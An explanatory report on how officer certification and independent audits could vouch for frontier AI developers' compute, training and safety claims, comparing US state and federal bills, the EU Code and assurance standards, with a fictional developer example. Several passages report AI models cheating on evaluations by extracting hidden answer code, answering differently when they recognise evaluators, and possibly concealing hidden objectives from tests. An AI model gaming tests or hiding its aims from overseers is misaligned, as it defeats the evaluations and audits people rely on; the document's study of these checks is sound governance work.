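# Officer certification and independent audit of AI developers' safety, compute and training claims

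## What a developer claims and who can vouch for it

AI developers publish a good deal about their own models, including how much computing power a model took, how they trained it and what their safety tests found. Outsiders can rarely check any of it. Officer certification and independent attestation are two old ways of making such statements more credible, and company accounts use both. The chief executive signs for the accounts, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required at US public companies since 2002, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on them. Legislators and researchers have proposed applying both practices to frontier developers, the companies that train the largest AI models.

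### Claims about compute, training and safety tests

A compute claim is a statement of how many arithmetic operations the chips performed in training a model. The typical claim is that a model took fewer than 10^26 operations, because current US laws and bills usually set the threshold for a frontier developer at that number. The claim is fairly simple when it covers one named training run. To show that it has never trained anything above the threshold, a developer would have to account for every job that ran in its data centres, and the jobs would have to add up to the data centres' full capacity, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out.

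Training claims describe how a developer trained a model. OpenAI, for example, states that it filters its training data to reduce the personal information in it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (simulated tasks in which a model learns from reward) for several weeks. A developer can record some training details and tie them to the finished model with a cryptographic fingerprint. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists the datasets, code, software versions, main settings, chip type, and start and end times.

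Other claims are poorly suited to audit. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the assumption that the model had not been trained in ways that would encourage it to hide relevant information. METR relied on OpenAI's assertions for this. No log would show it directly, so someone has to judge what the training would have taught the model, and two engineers with the same records could disagree.

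Evaluation claims report what safety tests found. A full claim covers the items listed in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which are the tests the developer ran, the points in training at which it ran them, and the results. Developers usually draw a conclusion from the results, and that conclusion is what most people read. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument using non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A badly supported claim can still be true, but someone who reads only the claim cannot tell how well it is supported.

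*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) names users, policymakers, investors and insurers as people who need to know whether developers' promised safeguards exist. Outside evaluators need to know what developers did too. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max case, METR's assessment could have been wrong if OpenAI's account of the training had been wrong. None of these people can tell from a published result exactly what conditions the developer tested under, or whether it softened or withheld a bad finding. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates self-reported evaluations as highly feasible but says they provide "very little confidence" on their own.

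### The officer's certificate and the auditor's attestation

An officer certification is a signed statement by a named senior officer that a claim is true, made under threat of personal or corporate penalty. The penalty distinguishes it from a press release and gives one identifiable person a motive to investigate the claim. The officer must usually make a reasonable inquiry before signing, meaning the investigation a careful person in the same position would make, but need not have watched the training run.

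An attestation is an independent practitioner's written conclusion on whether someone else's claim meets stated criteria. The rules come from accountancy. The main international standard for such work outside financial statements is ISAE 3000, which New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) reissued as *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2014). In an attestation engagement under that standard, someone other than the practitioner does the measuring, and the practitioner concludes whether the result is free from material misstatement, meaning an error or omission large enough to change a reader's decision. If the practitioner also does the measuring, it is a direct engagement. Much outside testing of AI models has been closer to a direct engagement, because the evaluator runs its own tests and reports its own numbers, and may not check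 the developer's published claims.

The criteria used to measure a claim can greatly change the result. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours if the doubtful attempts were excluded. METR considered none of the three robust. An auditor asked to attest to "a time horizon of 11 hours" would first need to know which counting rule the developer had used.

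Practitioners offer two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute confidence, expressed as a positive opinion such as "in our opinion, the statement that training took fewer than 10^26 operations is fairly stated". For limited assurance, the weaker level, the practitioner does less work, accepts a greater risk of missing a material misstatement, and says only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the statement is wrong. A hurried reader could confuse the two wordings. XRB asks that limited assurance still raise the reader's confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential", which is a low bar, and attaches no percentage to either level. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels, for audits of frontier developers.

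An attestation involves three parties: the responsible party, who answers for the subject of the claim (here, the developer); the practitioner, who examines the claim; and the users, who rely on the practitioner's report. According to ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, either the responsible party or the users may hire the practitioner, who must demonstrate independence in both cases. ICAEW also sees a danger in companies putting these reports on their websites, where they reach people who may not understand what the reports are for. It wants practitioners to accept such work only if they can identify a typical user. That is hard for a frontier model, because an insurer and a legislator may both read the report and may disagree about how large an error would change their minds.

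The certifying officer belongs on the developer's side of this arrangement. In 2001 the Journal of Accountancy used a corporate officer who oversees the company's compliance with a law as its example of a responsible party, and said that this officer typically gives the practitioner a written assertion about that compliance. PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, an attestation standard of the US audit regulator, also calls for the practitioner to obtain a written assertion in most cases, and to restrict the use of the report if there is none. An officer's certificate could serve as that assertion, and the practitioner would then attest to the same statement the officer had signed.

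The certificate makes an officer inside the company responsible for the claim. The officer can order any engineer to explain any log, but also has an interest in the product that the claim helps to sell. The outside auditor who provides the attestation should have no stake in the answer, but sees largely what the company chooses to show. The case for having both is that each roughly makes up for the other's weakness.

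Officer certification and independent audit are not two separate checks. In the lightest form of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, the auditor works partly from the company's written representations and its statements about how it trained the model. If the officer is mistaken or lying, that part of the auditor's evidence is wrong in the same way. Brundage and colleagues expect audits at the lower levels to catch honest errors more readily than deliberate deception.

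### Three ways of being unable to inspect a system

The common claim that nobody can really inspect a frontier AI system covers three different obstacles, which affect the certifying officer and the independent auditor unequally.

An officer may have every right to look and still miss what matters for lack of skill or time. Developers generally try to keep the reward signal in training away from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to conceal its intentions. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a failure to do this. By Anthropic's own report, a technical error had exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed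 for a long time. Although the company held all the evidence, an Anthropic officer who certified in that period that it kept reward away from the reasoning would have signed a false statement in good faith.

Auditors also run short of skill and time. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks that even a million documents don't help an auditor, because auditors chiefly need access to people, and that an audit team has to match the development team role for role. Few firms could meet that standard today. Still, a practitioner can hire experts, and under ISAE 3000 must refuse work that the team lacks the competence to do. The shortage is a bigger problem for the officer, who signs for everything alone and can hardly decline.

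Lack of access is mainly a problem for the auditor, since the logs, weights and staff all belong to the officer's own company. For its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received access to the model through an interface, including a version without the usual guardrails, and OpenAI's answers to a set of key claims. OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR says this review did not change its conclusions. But it also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public should therefore not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

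A larger exercise went further but met the same limit. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a range of private information. None had a right to approve the joint report, but each could make redactions and could withdraw silently before agreeing to any disclosure. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies shaped some of its judgements. These terms would be unusual in accounting, where ISAE 3000 requires a practitioner to decline an engagement, unless the law requires it, if the client's restrictions would prevent the practitioner from reaching a conclusion.

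More access would solve this, at least in principle. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving embedded outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and a right to publish. Krywko reports two objections: that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it harder to criticise them, and that Anthropic would keep a right to redact sensitive material, though not findings that were merely unfavourable. Both objections concern the terms of access, so better terms could answer them.

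Even full access to a model does not show what it will do. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set by training. An engineer can read ordinary source code and work out what the program does in a given case, but nobody can yet do that reliably with the weights of a large model. Developers and auditors therefore rely on running the model and observing its behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* why such testing cannot verify some claims, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals a hidden objective during tests produces the same test record as a model without one, and more tests of the same kind do not distinguish them.

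Models respond to who seems to be asking. Krywko describes an August 2026 experiment in which researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, kept the tasks fixed and varied who the model believed it was addressing. The effects were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the person appeared to work at an AI laboratory. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, says this recognition is no longer visible in newer models.

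Seth and Sankarapu cite some evidence on the other side. In that work, linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its output, caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. They note that this took access to the weights, the internal activity and special test data, which independent verifiers under current rules do not have. The researchers also had to know which answers were deceptive in order to score the probes. A signer who wants to rule out an objective that nobody has yet seen has no such answers to check against. Officers and auditors therefore both face this obstacle, but only for certain claims. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for showing that a model has a given capability, or for putting bounds on bias.

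### Verification and blame

An officer's signature under threat of penalty always settles in advance who will answer for a claim if it proves false. Whether it also gives the reader good grounds for believing the claim depends on what the officer, and the auditor after them, were able to find out.

*Position* (2026), a paper on common record formats for AI governance, makes a related distinction between a record's integrity and its truth. Cryptography can show that nobody has altered a record since the developer made it, but showing that the record was true to begin with takes outside validation. Under the paper's proposal, independent auditors would provide that validation by issuing attestations tied to the same records. False inputs could still slip through, but deception would be harder, and a false claim would become "provable rather than merely disputable" afterwards. Without outside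 validation, according to the paper, the records could be complete in form but unreliable. An officer who expects such proof to emerge will presumably ask harder questions before signing. However, the deterrent works only if false claims are discovered, and a false claim about catastrophic risk may not be discovered until the catastrophe happens.

A developer's claims about compute concern past events that left records on machines and in electricity bills. A claim that a model has no hidden objective is harder to check, because it concerns behaviour that no one has observed, in situations that have not arisen. Most claims about training and testing fall somewhere between these two. Which of all these claims can an officer and an auditor verify together, and for which can they only establish who is to blame if the claim is false?

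## What current laws and bills require developers to sign and have audited

In August 2024 the California legislature passed a bill that would have required a senior officer of each large AI developer to sign a yearly statement about the company's safety duties, and an outside auditor to sign a yearly report on the same duties. The governor vetoed the bill. Later laws and bills have borrowed much of its text. The requirement for an auditor's signature has reappeared almost word for word, but the requirement for an officer's signature has not.

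### SB 1047 and its two signatures

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its early drafts required a developer to send a new state agency an annual certificate of compliance, which the chief technology officer or a more senior officer had to sign under penalty of perjury. A developer could avoid most of the duties by determining in advance that a model would not have hazardous capabilities, but it had to certify the basis for that determination, also under penalty of perjury.

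Perjury in California is a felony with a sentence of two to four years. The prosecutor must show that the signer wilfully stated as true something material that they knew to be false. But under section 125 of the state's Penal Code, an unqualified statement of something the signer does not know to be true counts the same as a known falsehood. An officer who signed an unqualified certificate of compliance without checking it would have been at risk even if they had no idea that anything was wrong, so the exact wording of the certificate would have mattered a great deal.

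Wiener's amendments of August 2024 removed perjury from the bill and dropped the new agency, so the certificate became a statement to the state's attorney general. Earlier drafts had required a developer to provide "reasonable assurance" (here a legal standard, not the auditor's term) that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk, but the final bill required it to take reasonable care. This made the statement much easier to sign truthfully, because an officer can find out how carefully the company behaved without having to find out everything a model might do, which is hardly possible.

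The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train, and to some large modifications of them. The statement of compliance was due within 30 days of a model's first use or release, and then every year while the model stayed in use. It had to cover the harms the model could reasonably cause and the risk that the company's safety protocol would not prevent them. It also had to describe how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials reviewed, the testing behind the statement, and the contact details of any outsiders the officer relied on.

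That last requirement was a good one because it would have recorded the officer's inquiry at signing, before anyone knew whether the statement would turn out to be false. An officer who had only read two slides and asked one colleague would have had to disclose that or lie about it.

The penalties, however, had become weak. The California Legislature set none for the signing officer, whose exposure had fallen over six months from a prison sentence to whatever the general law might provide. The developer would have faced a civil penalty only if a violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. If a false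 statement caused no such harm or threat, the attorney general could have sought an injunction and other relief, but not that penalty.

In the version that reached the governor, a false signature exposed the outside auditor to greater and more explicit liability than the officer. From January 2026, each developer would have had to hire a third-party auditor every year and give it unredacted materials. The audit report had to assess the steps the company had taken to comply, list any violations, assess internal controls and carry the lead auditor's signature certifying the results. The bill barred auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation. An auditor who broke the audit rules intentionally or recklessly would have faced civil penalties of up to $10 million in total for related violations. The penalty clause singles out a paragraph about publishing the report, although the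 ban on misrepresentation is in the next one, but its general wording would still have covered a deliberate lie.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of where people used them. He did not specifically object to the signature requirement.

### The state laws that followed

California tried again a year later with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. It covers frontier developers, with the same training compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that states which catastrophic risks they test for, what thresholds they use, and what they do when a model crosses one. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries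 of their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A 2025 draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement before the final vote. The enacted law requires neither an audit nor an officer's certificate.

SB 53 relies on a ban on materially false or misleading statements. The ban covers what a frontier developer says about catastrophic risk from its models and how it manages that risk. For a large frontier developer, it also covers statements about whether the developer follows its framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the company.

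A developer can violate SB 53 without knowing that its statement was false. If the statement was false and material, the company is excused only if it acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds, so a company that publishes a claim without checking it can break the law through carelessness alone. This gives the company some of the motive to investigate that signing a certificate would give an officer, but SB 53 doesn't require any particular person in the company to investigate.

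New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to publish a framework and report incidents, and it bars false statements. An early draft included an audit clause, but the legislature removed it. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

In Illinois, by contrast, SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The legislature passed the bill in the spring of 2026. It includes the audit half of the arrangement that California gave up in 2024.

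### What the FRONTIER Act would audit

The main federal proposal began as a June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft as covering transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent verification organisations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, developed from it a month later, without the whistleblower section. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and a referral to committee on 23 July.

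The bill has three tiers, and each adds duties to those of the tier below. A frontier developer has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a very large frontier developer, the revenue threshold is $5 billion and the spending threshold is $10 billion. The middle tier would cover a laboratory that spends heavily but has little revenue, which could stay below California's $500 million revenue threshold.

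Large developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and every year they must hire a third party to audit their compliance. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result, although the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have access to all the records, systems and personnel reasonably necessary for the audit. Access to personnel matters if Maurice Chiodo is right that auditors need people more than documents. But the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises, and may restrict copying and even note-taking. Without notes, an auditor will struggle to show later why they reached a conclusion.

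The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework and explain any material deviation. It must describe the methods, the information the auditor reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the company has appointed senior people with enough power to carry out the framework. The lead auditor must sign to certify the results. Much of this follows SB 1047 closely. The bill doesn't specify reasonable or limited assurance, and only requires work consistent with "generally accepted auditing approaches", which hardly exist yet for frontier models.

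Neither the audit clause nor the rest of the FRONTIER Act requires an officer of the developer to sign anything. Large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement with the Commerce Department that names three points of contact. The first is responsible for receiving inquiries but does not have to vouch for anything. The auditor must examine the senior people responsible for the framework, but those people do not have to sign a statement that the company has followed it.

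The audit is also limited to compliance with the framework. Most of the claims that the public sees would appear in a separate transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. This report includes each assessment of catastrophic risk that the company made under its framework, the results, and the extent to which it used outsiders. The auditor may look at the report, and the audit would cover it if the developer commits to accurate reporting in its framework. But the bill does not require an auditor to determine whether the published results are true.

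Neither the transparency report nor the disclosure statement has to state how many operations it took to train a model, although the whole Act depends on that number. A company that believes it has stayed below 10^26 operations would not have to file anything or hire an auditor, so nobody would have signed its count if it turned out to be wrong.

### Knowing falsehoods and careless ones

The FRONTIER Act relies on a ban on false statements to keep the transparency report truthful, as California does. The federal ban is broader than California's in one way, because it covers any inaccurate statement or false impression about a required subject, whether or not the error is material. But it is also much narrower, because it applies only if the developer acted "knowingly".

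The bill also includes California's exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. In California, this exception separates careful mistakes from careless ones. It adds little to the federal bill, because a company that published a wrong result without checking it did not knowingly make a false statement and so would not violate the bill even without the exception. The exception might still protect a company that knowingly gave a slightly wrong impression by deliberately simplifying a result or by leaving out a detail for security reasons.

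The two rules would treat an unnoticed training error very differently. Anthropic had one that exposed some of its models' reasoning to the reward signal. Suppose a developer with such an error had stated in a required report that its training kept the reward away from the model's reasoning. It would not have violated the federal bill, because it did not know about the error. Under SB 53, if the statement concerned the management of catastrophic risk, a court would have to consider whether the company had reasonable grounds for making it, including what monitoring it had in place and whether anybody had looked at the results. The federal ban gives companies no reason to check for such errors and, at the margin, gives them a reason not to.

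A violation costs up to $1 million, and each day it continues counts as a separate violation. Failing to hire an auditor for a whole year could therefore cost $365 million. It is less clear whether a false sentence in a report is a single violation or a new one for each day it stays on the website. The first reading would cap the penalty at $1 million, which is trivial for a company that spends billions on training, while the second could make it serious.

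The developer pays in either case. The Commerce Secretary can suspend a dangerous model by emergency order, and an executive who wilfully violates such an order, or directs someone else to violate it, could go to prison for up to ten years. The Act sets no such personal penalty for a false safety claim. Existing federal law covers part of the gap. Under section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can face up to five years in prison. But a prosecutor would first have to establish who made the statement, and a report in the name of a company of several thousand people doesn't identify that person unless someone signs it by name.

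### Licensed verifiers for the largest developers

Very large developers would also have a second outside examiner, an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. The annual audit tests whether the company followed its framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework, monitoring and safeguards are good enough. The U.S. House bill defines good enough as risk mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is an unusual thing to ask of an auditor, because two competent organisations could agree on every fact in the same records and still disagree about whether faster drug research is worth a given chance of a cyberattack.

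The IVO's terms of access are better than those METR has worked under. The developer must give it unredacted materials and access to personnel and systems, and any security protocols must be reasonable and narrowly tailored. The IVO reports at least every six months, to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't withdraw or bargain before the department sees the report. The report must describe any material limit on scope or access. If the IVO concludes that an earlier finding no longer holds, it has seven days to submit a supplemental report.

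The responsible partner at the IVO signs a fuller certificate than the annual auditor does. The partner certifies, without a knowledge qualifier, that "the report is accurate and does not omit any material information", that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts, and that the work followed the regulations. After each report, the developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what steps it will take on the recommendations, and the partner signs another opinion on whether those steps are adequate. The developer must then send the department its own post-assessment report within 30 days. That report must give the name, address, email and telephone number of the IVO's partner, but nobody at the developer has to sign it.

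A false post-assessment report is nonetheless riskier for the company than a false transparency report. The bill penalises any material misrepresentation or omission in the post-assessment report, which is written for regulators, at up to $1 million per violation, even if the company didn't know about it. A developer is liable for errors in the transparency report only if they were deliberate, which is odd for a document written for the public.

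The people who do sign face little liability. An IVO may not knowingly make a material misrepresentation, but the civil penalties in that section apply only to developers. The IVO's main risk is losing its licence. The department must revoke the licence if the IVO breaks its duties, or if models it has verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had warned about the failing and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out. The IVO is immune from claims for loss when a catastrophic risk materialises, except for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The annual auditor has no licence to lose, and the FRONTIER Act sets no penalty for a lead auditor who certifies a false result, although contract law and professional rules may.

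One argument for the immunity is that a verifier liable for a catastrophe might have to insure against billions of dollars of losses while earning a fee of perhaps a few million, and no sensible firm would apply for a licence on those terms. The threat of losing the licence may also be enough of a deterrent for an organisation that only does verification, but it works less well on an individual partner, who can move to another firm.

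### The accord, the EU Code and the new Congress

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. On paper this resembles the layers of checking in a public company, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The executives signed a promise about how their companies will behave, and none of them certified that a particular claim about a particular model was true.

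In its July 2025 outline for a federal transparency law, Anthropic proposed that each developer, as a whole company, publish its framework and certify that it was complying. Lying about compliance would be illegal. More recently, Anthropic and Microsoft have floated ideas similar to the outside evaluation in the FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). OpenAI supports the bill itself, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September. Bogen, who works on AI governance at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, points out that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour without other tools.

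The European Union sets a lower threshold and presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk. Developers can show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the Code writes a safety framework and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model. The company also brings in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. The evaluators' work is closer to a direct engagement than to an attestation. Signatories must also assign responsibility for internal assurance, but the Code does not require an officer to certify the model report.

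The EU's penalties fall on the company too, at up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can be fined for giving incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request from the Commission, even if it was only negligent. In that respect the EU is closer to California than to the House bill.

The federal bill may change now that Democrats have won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Her version would widen the duty to report incidents and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to help build their successors with little human involvement.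 H.R. 9925 lapses when the present Congress ends in January, so any new version will have to be reintroduced.

Trahan has also reversed the bill's effect on the states. As introduced, the Act would prevent states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The July *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets. The clause would probably also have stopped a state from reviving SB 1047's officer statement, because that statement was a disclosure to a state about risk management. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan's outline of 19 November turns the clause into a floor, so more protective state laws would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of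 that month. If the final text keeps the floor, a state could require the signature that Congress has left out.

Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026), a law firm's account of a plan by Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, says she would require an independent audit to confirm a model's safeguards before release. The FRONTIER Act's annual audit could come many months after the public had started using the model. A House bill of 10 November, the American AI Security Act, would have the government check models instead. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to each covered model before release, and information about its training and safety tests. The bill's sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, argues that outside testing organisations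 lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace such a review.

Any of these bills would need the signature of a president who prefers voluntary arrangements. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan support for mandatory safety frameworks but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

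### Who signs

California and New York require neither the auditor nor the officer to sign. Illinois will be the first state to require a lead auditor's signature, starting in 2028, and the two federal signature requirements are only in a bill. Legislators still fairly clearly favor audits over officer statements. They have returned to audits repeatedly since 2024 but have not revived the officer's statement since Newsom's veto.

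An officer may still sign something, because attestation standards usually call for a letter of assertion from the company. But that letter goes to the auditor, and the public may never see it. The FRONTIER Act does not require the letter or set a penalty for a false one, so the officer's liability would depend on the terms the auditor negotiated and on general fraud law.

For Illinois, the lead auditor signs the annual audit report from 2028. The other instruments compare as follows.

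| Instrument and status in December 2026 | Who signs | In what words, on what subject | Penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early drafts (superseded) | Chief technology officer or more senior officer | Annual certificate of compliance, under penalty of perjury | Two to four years in prison for the signer |
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Chief technology officer or more senior officer | Annual statement of compliance, describing how the officer verified it | None specific to the officer; for the company, up to 10 or 30 per cent of training compute cost if the violation caused harm or imminent danger |
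| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Lead auditor | Certifies the results of the annual compliance audit | Civil penalties for the auditor, up to $10 million for related violations |
| SB 53, California (in force) | Nobody | Company may not make materially false or misleading statements on catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million per violation for the company |
| RAISE Act, New York (in force from January 2027) | Nobody | Company may not make false statements in its safety disclosures | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for the company |
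| FRONTIER Act, transparency report (bill) | Nobody | Company may not knowingly make inaccurate statements or convey false impressions | Up to $1 million per violation per day for the company |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit (bill) | Lead auditor | Certifies the results of an audit of compliance with the framework | None in the bill for the auditor |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment (bill) | IVO's lead partner | Certifies that the report is accurate and omits nothing material | Loss of the IVO's licence; liability only for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury |
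| White House accord (voluntary) | Company executives | Promise of internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor | None |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, backed by the AI Act) | The company, on joining the Code | Commitment to a framework, model reports and outside evaluation | Up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million for the company, for misleading answers to the Commission |

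## Stating a claim so that it can be checked

An officer or auditor needs a definite statement to sign. Developers usually write for customers and journalists, and they often don't specify which version of a model they mean, what date the claim applies to, or how large an error in a figure would matter. The first task is to rewrite such a claim so that two competent people with the same records would agree on whether it is true.

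Tarnbrook, a fictional developer, is the example from here on. It is about to release a model called Heron, and its draft announcement makes three claims:

- Claim A: "The model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations."
- Claim B: "Every evaluation our safety framework requires was run on the released version, and the results are as reported."
- Claim C: "The model poses a low risk of catastrophe."

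Claim A is historical, because it describes a past event that left records. Claim B is procedural, because it concerns whether Tarnbrook followed its own rules and reported the outcome honestly. Claim C is a prediction about events that have not happened and may never happen, although in a press release it sounds as factual as the other two.

### The parts of a checkable claim

A checkable claim identifies its subject precisely. For Heron, that means giving a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, since a company can reuse a product name. The claim also specifies the criteria and what the measurement includes. It is dated, because developers keep changing their systems, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. It also specifies in advance how large an error would be material.

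*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) proposes a similar list for safety claims and adds the threat model (who might cause what harm, and how), the evidence, and the decision that depends on the claim. The decision is easy to forget, but a reader should know whether Tarnbrook would have released Heron whatever the tests found.

Most of the difficulty is in the criteria. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international rules for this kind of work, and IAASB's *International Standard on Assurance Engagements ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) requires criteria to pass five tests:

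- Relevant criteria produce information that helps the intended readers make decisions.
- Complete criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions.
- Reliable criteria let different practitioners reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances.
- Neutral criteria produce information that is free from bias.
- Understandable criteria produce information that the intended readers can follow.

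AI claims often fail on reliability, as METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol would if there were no agreed rule for counting cheating. IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Guidance on Applying ISAE 3000 (Revised) to Sustainability* (2021) gives a more ordinary example, in which a health regulator asks hospitals to report the percentage of certain patients who received "an appropriate care package within 7 days" of discharge. The regulator developed this measure through a proper public process, but it is unsuitable because nobody defined "appropriate" or "care package", or specified whether a day means a calendar day or 24 hours. A commitment in a safety framework to "appropriate testing before major releases" has the same defect.

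Auditors may normally presume that criteria are suitable if they come from the law or from a recognised expert body with an open process. Tarnbrook has no such criteria for most of what it wants to claim, so it must write its own and let readers see them, and the auditor must examine them. Tarnbrook cannot use vaguer criteria by asking for limited assurance, because under the IAASB guidance, criteria that are too vague for reasonable assurance are also too vague for limited assurance.

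### Claim A and the meaning of "trained"

Heron's pretraining on a very large body of text took 7.1 × 10^25 operations. Reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning took another 1.9 × 10^25. Earlier, Tarnbrook's engineers had used 1.4 × 10^25 operations on a failed first attempt, whose weights they discarded. The total is 7.1, 9.0 or 10.4 × 10^25, depending on what counts as one training run, and the highest figure is over the threshold.

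The FRONTIER Act would count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the lowest figure will not do for an American reader. The abandoned attempt is arguable. It added nothing to Heron's weights, so Tarnbrook can reasonably leave it out of a claim about Heron, but not out of a claim about how much computing the company has used. The certifiable version discloses the choice:

> Tarnbrook used 9.0 × 10^25 operations, plus or minus 5 per cent, to train the version of Heron it released on 1 March 2027, whose fingerprint appears below. The count follows the method in the annex and covers pretraining, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. It excludes 1.4 × 10^25 operations on an earlier attempt whose weights Tarnbrook discarded.

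Whether 5 per cent is accurate enough depends on how close the figure is to the threshold. The IAASB guidance describes a chief executive whose bonus requires a customer satisfaction score of at least 75 per cent. The company reports 77 per cent, but this is 3 points too high, so the executive missed the target and the error is probably material. If the target were 90 per cent, the same error might not matter. Heron's true count would cross the 10^26 threshold if it were 12 per cent higher than reported. If Tarnbrook had reported 4 × 10^25, the true figure could have been twice as high and still been below the threshold.

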